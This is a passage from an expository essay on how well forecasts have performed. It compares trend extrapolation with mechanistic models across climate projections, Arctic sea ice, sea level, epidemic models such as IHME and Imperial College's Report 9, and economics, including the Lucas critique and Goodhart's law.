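Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity, and *F*₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, 3.7 watts per square meter. If forcing rises by 1 watt per square meter and temperature rises by 0.5°C, the implied response is 3.7 × 0.5, or 1.85°C. A projection with a 2 watts per square meter rise in forcing and 1°C of warming has the same implied response, although the warming is twice as large.

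On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed the first test passed the second, and one that had passed the first failed the second.

James Hansen and colleagues at NASA made the best known of the five in 1988, and it featured in testimony to Congress that year. Their middle scenario, which they thought "perhaps the most plausible", overestimated later warming by about 54%. But its forcing grew 27% faster than it did in reality, largely because the scenario included too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases that governments had just begun to restrict. The model's response to forcing was therefore about 21% too strong (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty, and the rest of the error came from its inputs.

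J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was the one that failed only the second test. It forecast the rise in temperature very accurately. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the comparison, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the model was too sensitive and its forcing too low, so the two errors canceled. Anyone who had checked only the temperature would have ranked Mitchell's model near the top and trusted it for a future in which the errors might not cancel.

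The table gives some of the skill scores from the comparison. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the projection did no better than a forecast of no change.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
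| Hansen, 1988, low scenario | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Rasool and Schneider scored badly on both counts because their formulation omitted some of the ways the upper atmosphere and water vapor affect the result. Schneider identified the fault in 1975 and published a far more accurate projection with Thompson in 1981. When a trend line fails, the forecaster has no comparable part to inspect and replace.

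The average score is the same in both columns, so allowing for forcing changed which projections scored well but did not make them more accurate as a group. The method assumes that temperature responds linearly to forcing, which fails for Hansen's low scenario, where forcing stops rising after 2000 while the oceans are still warming in response to earlier increases. Scientists also do not know the actual forcing precisely, mainly because the cooling effect of airborne particles is hard to measure. Some of the resulting intervals are so wide that passing the test means little. The 17 projections are not independent, since three of them are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model.

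For someone who wants to know what a cut in emissions would achieve, the score of 14 out of 17 is somewhat reassuring, because that question depends on getting the climate's response right. Predicting how hot 2050 will be also requires getting emissions right, so the relevant score is 10 out of 17. The same distinction applies to the hindcasts of Wright's law, which took later production as given.

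Physical models were most valuable at the start of this period, just before the trend turned, when extrapolation would have done worst. In the early 1970s scientists believed the world had been cooling for a few decades, so anyone who extrapolated would have forecast more cooling or no change. Since then the warming has been fairly close to a straight line, and extrapolating from the 1990s onward would have worked well.

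### Are the models tuned to the past?

Critics object that a climate model's match with past temperatures proves little, because modelers knew those temperatures when they built it. Modelers adjust uncertain numbers in the cloud formulas, and can keep adjusting them until the simulated 20th century matches the temperature record. The objection is partly correct. Hausfather and colleagues concede that simulations of past climate are not always independent of this tuning, and the developers of one German model describe lowering the model's climate sensitivity to match the observed warming.

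Tuning can hide errors as well as remove them. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while particles from burning coal cool it. A highly sensitive model with strong cooling from particles can reproduce the same past temperatures as a less sensitive model with weak cooling, but the two project different future warming if factories clean up their smoke. Models built from causes can therefore have the same problem as exponential and logistic curves, which can fit the same past data and then diverge.

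The old projections are a good reply, because nobody could have tuned a model in 1970 to warming that had not happened. Their success supports the physics that the old and new models share, but it does not by itself validate today's models, which are far more complex and contain many more adjustable numbers. Schmidt is somewhat more confident because the simple energy-budget models published before 1988 and the later full simulations of the atmosphere both did well.

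Modelers can also test a model against quantities that nobody used to tune it. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated in 1967 that extra CO2 would warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. A brighter sun would warm both. Later measurements showed the stratosphere cooling, a result that tuning a model to fit surface temperatures would not have guaranteed.

So the objection rules out the fit to past warming as evidence, but it doesn't affect the other evidence. Arctic sea ice is a harder test than global temperature, because many local errors and fluctuations cancel when temperature is averaged over the whole planet.

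### Sea ice: three methods, three dates

Arctic sea ice shrinks every summer to a minimum in September. Scientists call the ocean nearly ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometers remain. Climate models at first underestimated the long-term decline. In *Arctic sea ice decline*, Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007) found that September ice had shrunk by 7.8% per decade since 1953, compared with 2.5% in the average model. No model run had lost ice as fast as the Arctic had, and the summer minimum was about 30 years ahead of the average forecast. They saw evidence that natural fluctuations had sped up the loss and that the models responded too weakly to greenhouse gases.

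Summer Arctic sea ice reached record lows in 2007 and 2012. In *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?*, Overland and Wang (2013) compared three ways of forecasting the first nearly ice-free summer and nicknamed them "trendsetters", "stochasters" and "modelers".

- The trendsetters extrapolated the volume of ice, which takes account of thickness as well as area. ARCUS (2013), a consortium for Arctic research, reports that volume had fallen by 75% since the 1980s, a faster percentage decline than that of extent, the area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover. Extrapolation gave a date of 2020 or earlier.
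- The stochasters assumed that sudden large losses like those of 2007 and 2012 would recur at random. It would take several more to reach the threshold, which gave a date of 2030, plus or minus ten years.
- The modelers used climate models, which gave 2040 at the earliest. The median was close to 2060.

Overland and Wang thought that most models lost ice too slowly, and that the choice between methods depended on the relative weight one gave to data and models. This was a reasonable view after the record low of 2007. They had earlier tried a compromise in *A sea ice free summer Arctic* (Wang and Overland 2009), where they selected six models by comparing them with observations, started them from the ice extents of 2007 and 2008, and got an expected date of 2037.

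The trendsetters' date has passed, and in September 2020 the ice still covered nearly four times the threshold area. *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), gives the 2026 minimum as 4.60 million square kilometers, on September 12. The 20 lowest minimums in NSIDC's nearly 48-year satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years, but within those years the ice has hardly declined. In 15 of them the minimum was between 4.1 and 4.8 million square kilometers (Thoman, *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, 2026).

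Ice volume also fell more slowly from 2010 to 2024, at about a seventh of its long-term rate, according to England, Polvani and colleagues (2025) in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*. They describe the forecasts of an ice-free summer before 2020 as "overly alarmist" in hindsight.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the slowdown. England and colleagues searched large sets of climate simulations and found that nearly 20% contained a slowdown at least as marked over the same two decades, despite rising emissions. They conclude that natural fluctuations have offset much of the loss. Other researchers point to the ice itself. Thoman observes that the ice left in September now lies mostly north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is much shorter. Climate.us' *Arctic sea ice 2026 summer minimum extent tied for 10th lowest* (2026) describes a "new normal" in which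 most of the thick old ice has gone and thin ice forms each winter and melts each summer. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Reveals North Pacific Warming Slows Arctic Summer Sea Ice Loss* (2025) summarizes research that attributes part of the slowdown to warming in the North Pacific.

These explanations lead to different forecasts, and we cannot tell from the 20-year record which is right. If a fluctuation has been masking the decline, the decline should resume, and in the simulations ice shrinks faster than usual after such a pause. England and colleagues estimate a nearly one in two chance that the slowdown will last another five years, and a one in four chance that it will last another ten. If the ice that melts easily has already gone, the old rate may not return.

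*Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* (Chan, Silvano and Josey, 2026) reports that the 20-year trend in Arctic winter sea ice had become statistically insignificant by the early 2020s, and that two very low winters made it significant again. The 30-year trend showed a decline throughout. A regulation that applied only while the 20-year trend was significant would have lapsed and then come back into force, even though the underlying cause had not changed.

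Only the extrapolation of volume has clearly failed so far, because the dates predicted by the other two have not arrived. The models deserve limited credit. Their projected ice loss was too slow in 2007, and a method that allows for both rapid loss and a 20-year pause is hard to refute. Two simulation studies, in 2011 and 2015, indicated that long pauses could happen while the planet warmed, but they did not forecast this one. The people who extrapolated the trend mistakenly treated the rapid losses after 2004 as the underlying rate. Several later studies suggest that natural fluctuations contributed at least as much as greenhouse gases to that steep decline.

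More sophisticated statistics do not remove this risk. Diebold and Rudebusch (2019), in *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic*, fitted curves to several decades of satellite data and found that the best fit declined at an increasing rate. That curve implied an almost 60% chance of an effectively ice-free Arctic sometime in the 2030s. This could still happen, but the ice minimums since then have shown no sign of the acceleration.

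### Emissions on the horizontal axis

A forecaster can also fit a simple line against a cause instead of the date. September Arctic sea ice area has fallen roughly in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted. *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6* (Notz and SIMIP Community, 2020) estimates a loss of 2.73 square meters per ton between 1979 and 2014. Researchers who fit AI scaling laws similarly plot a model's error against its training compute instead of its release date.

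The advantage of using emissions, as with Wright's law, is that the line can predict the effects of policy. If emissions halve, it implies that the ice will shrink half as fast. But using emissions instead of dates does not remove the noise. At 2.73 square meters of ice per ton of CO2, emissions of about 40 billion tons a year imply a loss of 1.1 million square kilometers per decade. From 2005 to 2024, the satellite records of extent show a loss of only about 0.3 million per decade. Over those 20 years, the line through emissions and the line through dates both predicted too much ice loss.

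Notz and the SIMIP Community also found an error like Mitchell's in current models. Of 40 models, 28 simulated a plausible loss of ice per ton of CO2, but only 11 did so per degree of warming. Those with realistic ice loss tended to warm the planet too much, so matching the observed loss does not show that a model gets the ice's response to warming right.

### Sea level, and how the IPCC grades evidence

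Forecasts of sea level have set a fitted relationship with a cause directly against models of the processes. In 2007 the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf compared sea level with global temperature since 1880 and fitted a simple rule:

rate of sea-level rise = *a* × (*T* − *T*₀),

where *T* is the global temperature, *T*₀ is the temperature at which sea level would be steady, and *a* is 3.4 millimeters a year per degree. At 1°C above *T*₀ the sea rises by 3.4 millimeters a year, and at 4°C by 13.6. For the IPCC's range of warming scenarios, the rule gave a rise of 0.5 to 1.4 meters between 1990 and 2100. The IPCC's own report of the same year gave 0.18 to 0.59 meters by the 2090s. Its authors had added up separate calculations for the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica.

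Each method had an obvious weakness. Rahmstorf's data covered less than one degree of warming, but he applied the rule to several degrees. Much of the past rise came from mountain glaciers, which contain only enough ice to raise the sea by about a third of a meter, so their share cannot keep growing. The ice sheets contain far more, and the 20th-century record doesn't show how they would behave in a much warmer climate. The process models could in principle represent these differences, but nobody could yet model how glaciers speed up as they flow into the sea. The IPCC left any future acceleration out of its range, which is partly why its figure was lower.

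Projections from later process models moved closer to those of the fitted rule. For high emissions, the IPCC's 2013 report projected 0.52 to 0.98 meters of sea level rise by 2100, and its 2021 report projected 0.63 to 1.01 meters. The earlier gap between the methods was a useful warning that one of them lacked something, though the later projections do not prove that Rahmstorf's rule was right.

The IPCC has a formal vocabulary for such disagreements. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree. *Likelihood* expresses a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The IPCC's 2013 report gave "medium confidence" to the ranges from process models. Fitted rules gave results up to twice as high, but the report assigned them "low confidence" because experts did not agree on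 their reliability.

They also lowered the probability attached to the process models' range. The range contained 90% of the calculated outcomes, but they called it only "likely", to allow for errors that all the models might share. Armstrong's warning that calculated intervals tend to be too narrow applies to mechanistic models too, and here the forecasters acted on it, although the size of the adjustment was a matter of judgment.

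The IPCC's 2021 report estimated the planet's sensitivity to CO2 from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century and the climates of the distant past. It concluded that a doubling of CO2 would eventually cause a "likely" warming of 2.5 to 4°C, compared with 1.5 to 4.5°C in the 2013 report. Agreement between these kinds of evidence is more informative than agreement between similar models, because a mistake about clouds does not affect past temperatures estimated from the chemistry of ancient shells. Some of the newest models warmed faster than the evidence supported, and the IPCC used the evidence to constrain its temperature projections instead of simply averaging the models.

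The 2021 report included evidence even when it was graded low confidence. Calculations of rapid ice-sheet collapse received that grade, but the report still stated that sea-level rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 could not be ruled out with very high emissions. An engineer designing a flood barrier to last a century needs to know about that possibility, although how much to spend on protection depends on costs as well as evidence.

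## Epidemiology: curves that bend when people respond

Epidemic forecasters learn within weeks whether they were right, so they have far more past forecasts to check than climate scientists do. But they also have to predict how people will behave. After an alarming forecast, people may stay at home and governments may close schools, which slows the disease. The exponential curve at the start of an epidemic therefore eventually bends. Forecasters can take the shape of the bend from earlier epidemics or calculate it from the way infections spread.

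### Farr's law and the AIDS projections

William Farr, who compiled England's mortality statistics, proposed in 1840 that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical, bell-shaped curve, a pattern epidemiologists call Farr's law. In 1866 he forecast the end of an outbreak of rinderpest, a cattle disease, while cases were still rising. As *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* explains, Farr had noticed that the ratio of each four-week total to the previous one was falling. Once the ratio dropped below 1, cases would decline. The outbreak did end, but possibly because Parliament ordered the slaughter of infected cattle that year, which Farr's calculation did not account for.

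In 1990 the American epidemiologists Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS. The law treats an epidemic as a bell curve, in which the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's shrinks by a constant factor. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura 2007) gives their factor as 0.8647, based on American cases from 1982 to 1987. Their data showed 19,333 new cases in 1987, and their curve projected 21,978 for 1988, a ratio of 1.137. Multiplying that ratio by 0.8647 gives 0.983, so projected cases fall to 21,604 in 1989. Multiplying again gives 0.850, so they fall to 18,363 in 1990. By 1995 the curve is down to 921 cases a year, and the epidemic totals about 200,000 cases.

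The actual count passed that total almost immediately. Rothenberg (1993), in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, reports 230,941 cases through 1991 and a provisional 284,840 through 1992. The count therefore rose by about 54,000 in 1992, while the curve implies a rise of about 8,600. Late reports of earlier cases cannot explain a gap that large.

Bregman and Langmuir's curve fitted all six years of data closely, but better evidence was available outside the series. Critics immediately pointed to a survey of HIV infection from the late 1980s. According to Nishiura, the survey implied that about five times as many people already carried the virus as the curve predicted would develop AIDS. Most people with HIV took years to become ill, so the infections behind many future cases had already happened. Testing blood provided information that curve fitting could not, as measuring the pond did in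 the duckweed example.

Back-calculation makes use of this delay. It takes the number of people infected in each earlier year, multiplies it by the share who become ill after the intervening number of years, and adds the results to get the AIDS cases in a given year. According to Rothenberg, it was the standard method for AIDS projections by 1993. It works best for short-term projections, because cases in the distant future depend on infections that have not happened yet.

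Other extrapolations of AIDS cases did quite well. Five of them, using various formulas, projected between 185,000 and 324,000 cases through 1991, and the reported number was 230,941. Projections from four models of the epidemic process ranged from 143,000 to 750,000. But the choice of formula mattered a lot when the record was short. Rothenberg calculates that a straight line through the data up to 1984 predicts 11,068 cases by the end of 1992, while an exponential predicts 9.3 million. Behavior also changed. New HIV infections among gay men fell considerably from 1983–85 onward, years before AIDS cases could reflect the drop, so forecasters who continued the early growth projected too many cases.

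### The compartment model

In the 1920s William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick developed the second approach, which calculates the bend from the process of infection. Their model divides a population of *N* people into three compartments: *S* are susceptible, *I* are infected, and the rest have recovered or died. Each day,

change in *S* = −β × *I* × *S*/*N*

change in *I* = β × *I* × *S*/*N* − γ × *I*

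change in recovered = γ × *I*.

Here β is the number of people each infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. β depends on how many contacts people have and how easily the disease passes between them. The fraction *S*/*N* is the chance that a contact is still susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. If nobody recovered, the second equation would be the logistic equation, with β as the growth rate and the population as the ceiling.

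The *reproduction number*, *R*, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. In this model

*R* = (β/γ) × (*S*/*N*).

Cases grow while *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Its value at the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, is *R*₀. If *R*₀ is 2.4, growth stops once 58% of people have been infected, because only 42% are still susceptible and 2.4 × 0.42 is about 1. Many people are still infected at that point and go on infecting others, so in the model the disease eventually infects about 88% of the population.

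A 58% fall in contacts also brings *R* down to 1, by reducing β instead of *S*. Case counts may level off in much the same way, but if people resume their old contacts, *R* returns to nearly 2.4 and the epidemic starts again, whereas an epidemic that levelled off because too few susceptible people remained stays under control. In Wuhan, where the COVID-19 pandemic began, fewer than 0.5% of residents had a confirmed infection by the time new cases almost stopped. Even if the true share was many times higher, the fall in contacts must have bent the curve, so anyone who extrapolated the decline was also assuming that contacts would stay low.

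*A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* points out that nobody knows the infection rate of a new virus in advance, and that some modelers adjust it until their model reproduces the recorded deaths. In the first weeks of an epidemic, a compartment model is therefore partly a curve fit itself. Its advantage is that a user can change β to represent a policy and see the projected effect.

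### The IHME curve

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for every American state. White House officials cited them at press conferences. IHME had deliberately avoided compartment models. IHME's forecasting team (2020), in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, objected that these generally assumed random mixing and implied millions of deaths, and that few had forecast the peaks and declines that followed strict distancing. The team instead fitted a curve to the deaths themselves:

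cumulative death rate on day *t* = (*p*/2) × [1 + erf(*a*(*t* − *m*))].

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so the cumulative death rate rises from zero to *p*. Daily deaths follow the same symmetrical bell curve as in Farr's law. They peak on day *m*, and *a* sets how steeply they rise and fall.

Most states had too few deaths in March to determine these three numbers. IHME therefore used data from Wuhan, the only place in its records where an epidemic had run its course, to estimate how social distancing affected the size of the epidemic and the timing of its peak. It also assumed that states without a full set of distancing measures would adopt them within a week and keep them in force. By mid-April, it was using data from 13 places where deaths had peaked, most of them in Italy and Spain, and it assumed that states would adopt the measures within three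 weeks.

The first version forecast 81,114 American deaths over four months, with a 95% interval from 38,242 to 162,106. The April version forecast 60,308 by the end of July, with an interval from 34,063 to 140,381. The country had recorded more than 150,000 by then, which was just inside the first interval but above the second, even though the April version used more data. The first version also forecast that daily deaths would fall below 10 in early June, when hundreds of people were still dying each day. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that in several places that had passed their peak, deaths stayed high for longer and fell more slowly than a symmetrical curve allows.

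Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) had anticipated this. In mid-April, they wrote in *Caution Warranted* that the forecasts came from "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis" and might suffer from the fallacy of Farr's law. They doubted that distancing would have the same effect everywhere, since China had imposed tighter restrictions at an earlier stage. They also noted that the forecast for New York had jumped from 10,243 to 15,546 deaths in three days. People were reading the top of the interval as a worst case, although the model implied that fewer than 5% of the population would catch the virus. Jewell and colleagues thought the forecasts might be reliable only in the short term.

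Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends IHME by arguing that people mistook its model's conditional projection for a forecast of what would actually happen. This is fair for the July total, because IHME's forecasting team had written that its figures covered only a first wave with continued distancing, and many states relaxed their rules in May. But the defense does not excuse errors that appeared before any state relaxed its rules.

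*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) examined IHME's next-day forecasts of deaths. From March 30 to April 2, actual deaths fell outside the 95% intervals in between 51% and 76% of states, when this should have happened in about 5%. The forecasts were mostly too high on March 30 and mostly too low on March 31, which suggests that irregular reporting of deaths caused part of the error. A hospital planner still needs an interval that allows for irregular reporting. In April, actual deaths fell inside the intervals in far more states, but mainly because IHME had widened the intervals. The central forecasts were no more accurate.

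In early May IHME moved to a hybrid model, which still fitted a curve to deaths but then used the result in a compartment model with an extra group for people who had caught the virus and could not yet pass it on. At the end of the month it dropped the bell curve from the first stage. Adding a mechanism did not immediately fix the intervals. Marchant and colleagues found that, after the major revision, deaths fell inside the next-day interval for May 2 in only 45% of states.

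### Imperial College's scenarios

The most influential compartment-style model of that spring came from Imperial College London. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published its results on March 16 in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, known as Report 9. They simulated individual people in Great Britain and the United States, with about a third of infections occurring at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community. They set *R*₀ at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and assumed that 0.9% of infected people in Britain would die.

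In the simulation, 81% of the population caught the virus if nobody reacted, and about 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Ferguson and colleagues described this lack of any reaction as "unlikely". They then simulated policies by reducing contacts in each setting and assuming how many people would comply. For instance, they assumed that half of households would obey a request to quarantine when one member fell ill. The table gives their results for Britain with *R*₀ at 2.4. The ranges depend on how many intensive care cases the government waits for before it acts.

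| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Isolate cases, quarantine their households, distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Isolate cases, quarantine their households, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | About twice capacity |
| The same, with schools and universities closed | 8,700–39,000 | Within capacity |

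Britain announced a lockdown a week later. The figure of 510,000 deaths applied only if people and governments did not react. They did, so the lower death toll that followed cannot show that the figure was wrong. An epidemic scenario that frightens people helps prevent the outcome it describes, unlike chip roadmaps, which could help make their own figures come true.

The benefit of the lockdown is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with voluntary caution alone, a scenario that Ferguson and colleagues' table doesn't include. Subtracting the actual deaths from the model's 510,000 doesn't give the number of lives the lockdown saved, because many people would have stayed at home without an order. Ferguson and colleagues themselves thought such spontaneous changes highly likely.

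Even when a scenario has been averted, researchers can test its inputs, such as the fatality rate and the effect of school closures on contacts, against later data. They can also check whether the advice depends on the uncertain numbers. Report 9 projected 410,000 deaths without any reaction if *R*₀ was 2.0 and 550,000 if it was 2.6, but the order of the policies in its table stayed the same. That order was more useful to a government than any of the individual totals. It did depend on assumptions about compliance, which nobody had been able to test over many months. The report was strong evidence that the milder policy would overwhelm hospitals, but a case for lockdown also needed evidence about the economic and ethical consequences, which the report left out.

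### What the forecast comparisons found

Researchers can check forecasts of an epidemic's actual course against what happened, and they did so on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models that covered many countries. For forecasts issued in July 2020, the median error in total deaths rose from 1.8% at one week ahead to 24.6% at twelve weeks. These percentages make the models look better at predicting new deaths than they were, because total deaths include everyone who had died before the forecast, so a one-week forecast is unlikely to miss by much.

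Whether a model represented causes did not determine its rank. At six weeks, IHME's hybrid and a largely statistical model from Los Alamos National Laboratory tied with an error of 10.6%, and a compartment model from MIT had an error of 13.6%. Imperial College's regular forecasts, which by then covered many countries, overestimated deaths by a median of 47.7% at six weeks. Friedman and colleagues think that models of transmission tend to overestimate deaths because they often leave out people's reactions. When an outbreak worsens, people become more careful and governments impose restrictions, so exponential growth rarely lasts as long as the equations predict. Several members of the group worked on IHME's models, so the rankings warrant some caution, though the group published its data and code.

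IHME's original bell curve predicted the timing of peak deaths comparatively well. Eight weeks ahead, its median error was 27 days, tied for the lowest among the models tested, while the highest was 54 days. But even a 27-day error is too large for a hospital deciding when to cancel surgery.

Prediction intervals often widened too slowly as forecasters looked further ahead. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) examined forecasts of daily deaths in New York State. For a model from the University of Texas, 14.6% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals for forecasts made one day ahead, and 67.5% for those made fourteen days ahead. A planner who had checked only the next-day forecasts would have trusted the two-week ones far too much.

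Combining models worked better than choosing one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a university laboratory in Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. The ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts, was more accurate than every model that contributed to it. The paper cites similar results for influenza, Ebola and dengue. The Hub's main ensemble for cases, described in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, took the median of the submitted forecasts, so one wildly wrong model could not move it far.

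Taking the median forecast does not correct an error that most of the models share. The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but Cramer and colleagues found that most teams made theirs conditional on some assumption about policy and behavior. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behavior would change during the forecast period. The forecasts could also affect the outcome, since the government published the ensemble every week. If readers responded to a predicted surge by avoiding each other, they would make the surge smaller and the forecast less accurate.

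### Next week's beds and next month's lockdown

The delay between infection and illness largely determines which kind of model a decision needs. Most people who will enter the hospital with COVID-19 next week are already infected, so a lockdown that begins today will hardly change next week's admissions. Ferguson and colleagues put the delay between a new measure and a visible effect on hospital cases at two to three weeks. Over that period, a forecaster can extrapolate recent admissions without knowing what the government will do. An ensemble of short-term forecasts, with intervals based on their past errors, is probably good enough evidence for a hospital to call in more nurses or postpone surgery. Even IHME's early curve helped the university's own hospitals decide that they needed more beds quickly. They did not need an accurate forecast of the national death toll for July to make that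 decision.

Beyond about three weeks, the outcome depends increasingly on infections that have not happened yet, and therefore on policy. A government choosing between closing schools and isolating cases needs to compare how the epidemic would develop under each policy. A curve fitted under one set of rules cannot provide that comparison, a problem similar to what economists call the Lucas critique. A mechanistic model can, provided there is evidence for the effect it assumes each measure has on contacts. The model's forecasting record is only indirect support, because a model can forecast accurately under existing policies and still be wrong about a new one.

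Governments can rely less on long forecasts by tying a measure to current data. Ferguson and colleagues simulated a rule that starts distancing when weekly intensive care cases pass one threshold and suspends it when they fall below another. They found this more robust to uncertainty about the virus than restrictions of a fixed length. But choosing the thresholds still requires extrapolation. With *R*₀ at 2.4 and an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, cases double about every five days, and grow roughly 7-fold in two weeks or 17-fold in three. A government that waits until its intensive care units are full therefore acts several doublings too late. Report 9 advised Britain to act before intensive care admissions reached 200 a week, although the country could provide about 5,000 intensive care beds.

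## Economics: relationships that fail when policy uses them

For decades before COVID-19, economists had argued about using curves fitted under one set of rules to choose a different set. Governments set tax rates and interest rates using statistical relationships, and the people affected can see the change and adjust to it, much as people did when they read about rising deaths. Yet economics also has some of the best-known cases of simple forecasts matching or beating causal models. These findings are compatible because forecasting an outcome and choosing a policy require different knowledge.

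### A car on a flat, dry road

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The record could be very accurate, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But it might become useless if any working part of the car changed, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still apply. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. Economists now usually call this property invariance.

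Haavelmo distinguished autonomy from persistence. A record of how a car's speed varies with pressure on the pedal might stay accurate for years if the owner kept the car in good repair and always drove on the same road. A long record shows that a relationship has persisted through the changes that happened to occur, but a regulator about to make a new kind of change needs to know whether the relationship will survive it.

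One of Haavelmo's examples involves banks. Suppose that prices rise whenever banks lend more than people save, and that banks respond by raising interest rates. Prices and interest rates will then rise together, and a plot will show a close positive relationship between them. In the same model, however, a higher interest rate discourages borrowing and slows the rise in prices. If a government relied on the plot and ordered banks to cut rates to hold prices down, it would therefore get more inflation. The plotted relationship depended on banks raising rates in response to excess lending, and the order would stop them from doing so. Haavelmo added that one cannot tell from an equation's form whether it is autonomous, so an analyst also has to know something about banks.

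### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages from 1861 to 1957 had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow plotted a similar relationship for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth. The American data of the 1960s fit the pattern well. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment low indefinitely if it tolerated somewhat higher inflation.

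Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected in the late 1960s, before the relationship had visibly failed, that it would last only as long as inflation surprised people. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), extended the objection to economic models in general. The version for the Phillips curve has four steps:

1. Sellers see the prices of their own goods before they learn what has happened to prices in general. A baker who can suddenly charge 5% more doesn't know whether people want more bread or everything has become more expensive.
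2. The baker guesses from experience. If general inflation has been steady, the rise probably reflects demand for bread, so the baker bakes more.
3. When a government unexpectedly stimulates the economy, all prices rise together. Many sellers make the baker's mistake and expand, so high inflation coincides with high output and low unemployment.
4. If the government adopts high inflation as a policy, sellers come to expect it, and a price rise that they expected gives them no reason to expand.

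In Lucas's model this becomes

output above normal = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where β is how strongly sellers respond when they think the relative price of their own goods has risen, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market. That share is

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

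Suppose that β is 1, people expect 2% inflation, and the two variances are equal, so that θ is 0.5. An economist who plots the data will find that output is 0.5% above normal when inflation is 3%, and 1% above normal when it is 4%. Extending the line to 6% inflation gives output 2% above normal, and the government may decide that this is worth the inflation. But once sellers expect 6%, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6), or zero. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² triples, θ falls to 0.25, and a surprise of the same size produces only half as much extra output as before.

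In 1975 American unemployment averaged 8.5% and inflation about 9%, far from any point on the Phillips curve of the 1960s. Lucas noted that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but had missed the "adverse" shift that followed. The decade is not a clean test of the expectations argument, because oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, and many Keynesian economists thought such shocks explained most of what happened. The strongest evidence for the argument is that Friedman and Phelps made it before the shift.

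The critique can also imply that a policy will have a larger effect than forecast. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax policy affects business investment, assuming that companies treat every tax change as permanent. But governments often offer investment tax credits to fight recessions, and companies that expect a credit to expire have a reason to buy machinery while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method implied. He assumed that companies adjust fully within a year, and expected a more realistic ratio to be somewhat smaller.

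Lucas accepted that economic forecasters kept their short-term forecasts accurate, even as the underlying relationships drifted, by regularly re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors. But he argued that this accuracy is no evidence that a model can compare policies. Economists can predict a policy's effects only if the people affected understand the rule behind it, because otherwise they cannot work out what those people will expect.

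### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Today Goodhart's law is usually stated more narrowly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This version describes a different failure from the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, the statistics still measured inflation and unemployment properly, but the relationship between the two had changed. Under the narrower version of Goodhart's law, the measure itself no longer reflects what it used to indicate.

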